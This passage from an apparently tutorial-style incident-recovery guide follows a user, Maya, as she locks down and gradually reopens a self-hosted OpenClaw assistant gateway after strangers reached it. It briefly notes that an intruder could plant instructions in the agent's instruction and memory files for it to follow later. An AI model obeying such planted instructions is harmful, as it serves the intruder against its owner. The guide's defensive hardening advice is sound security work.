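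**Remove unknown senders and devices.** Maya checks the lists in the settings file and the pairing approvals in the database. She also checks who may use commands and looks for any "*" entries. She then runs "openclaw devices list" and removes any device she can't match to one in the house, because a device with its own token may still have access after the gateway token is changed.

**Changed settings and scheduled tasks.** OpenClaw suggests checking where the gateway listens, how it authenticates, the chat policies, the permissions for running commands outside the sandbox, and the plugins. Comparing the settings file with an old backup is quicker than reading it line by line. Maya should also check the audit's suppressed findings, the installed skills, and the agent's instruction and memory files, where an intruder could leave instructions for the agent to follow later. Scheduled tasks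 need particular attention because they would run again as soon as the gateway started, without anyone sending a message.

**Reopen one step at a time.** The gateway starts again with almost everything off. These settings shorten the rollback configuration in OpenClaw's runbook and add the line for groups, since dmPolicy covers only private messages:

```json5
{
  gateway: { bind: "loopback" },
  channels: {
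    telegram: { dmPolicy: "disabled", groupPolicy: "disabled" },
  },
  tools: {
    exec: { security: "deny", ask: "always" },
    elevated: { enabled: false },
  },
}
```

In a container, where "loopback" would lock Maya out too, she would keep "lan" and publish the port on 127.0.0.1 instead.

She then restores access in this order:

1. She runs "openclaw doctor" and "openclaw security audit --deep" and deals with the critical findings.
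2. She admits her own Telegram account and has the friend repeat the stranger's message.
3. She adds Tom, then the club's group, and repeats Tom's attempt to use the bot there.
4. She sets up Tailscale Serve for her phone, leaves the router's port closed and repeats the test on mobile data.
5. She gives her own chat the shell back, with prompts this time.

OpenClaw advises owners to understand the result of each change before making the next. If Maya restored everything at once and the assistant then answered a stranger, she would have to undo it all to find the cause. She also writes down the warnings she has accepted so that she can tell them from new ones at the next audit.
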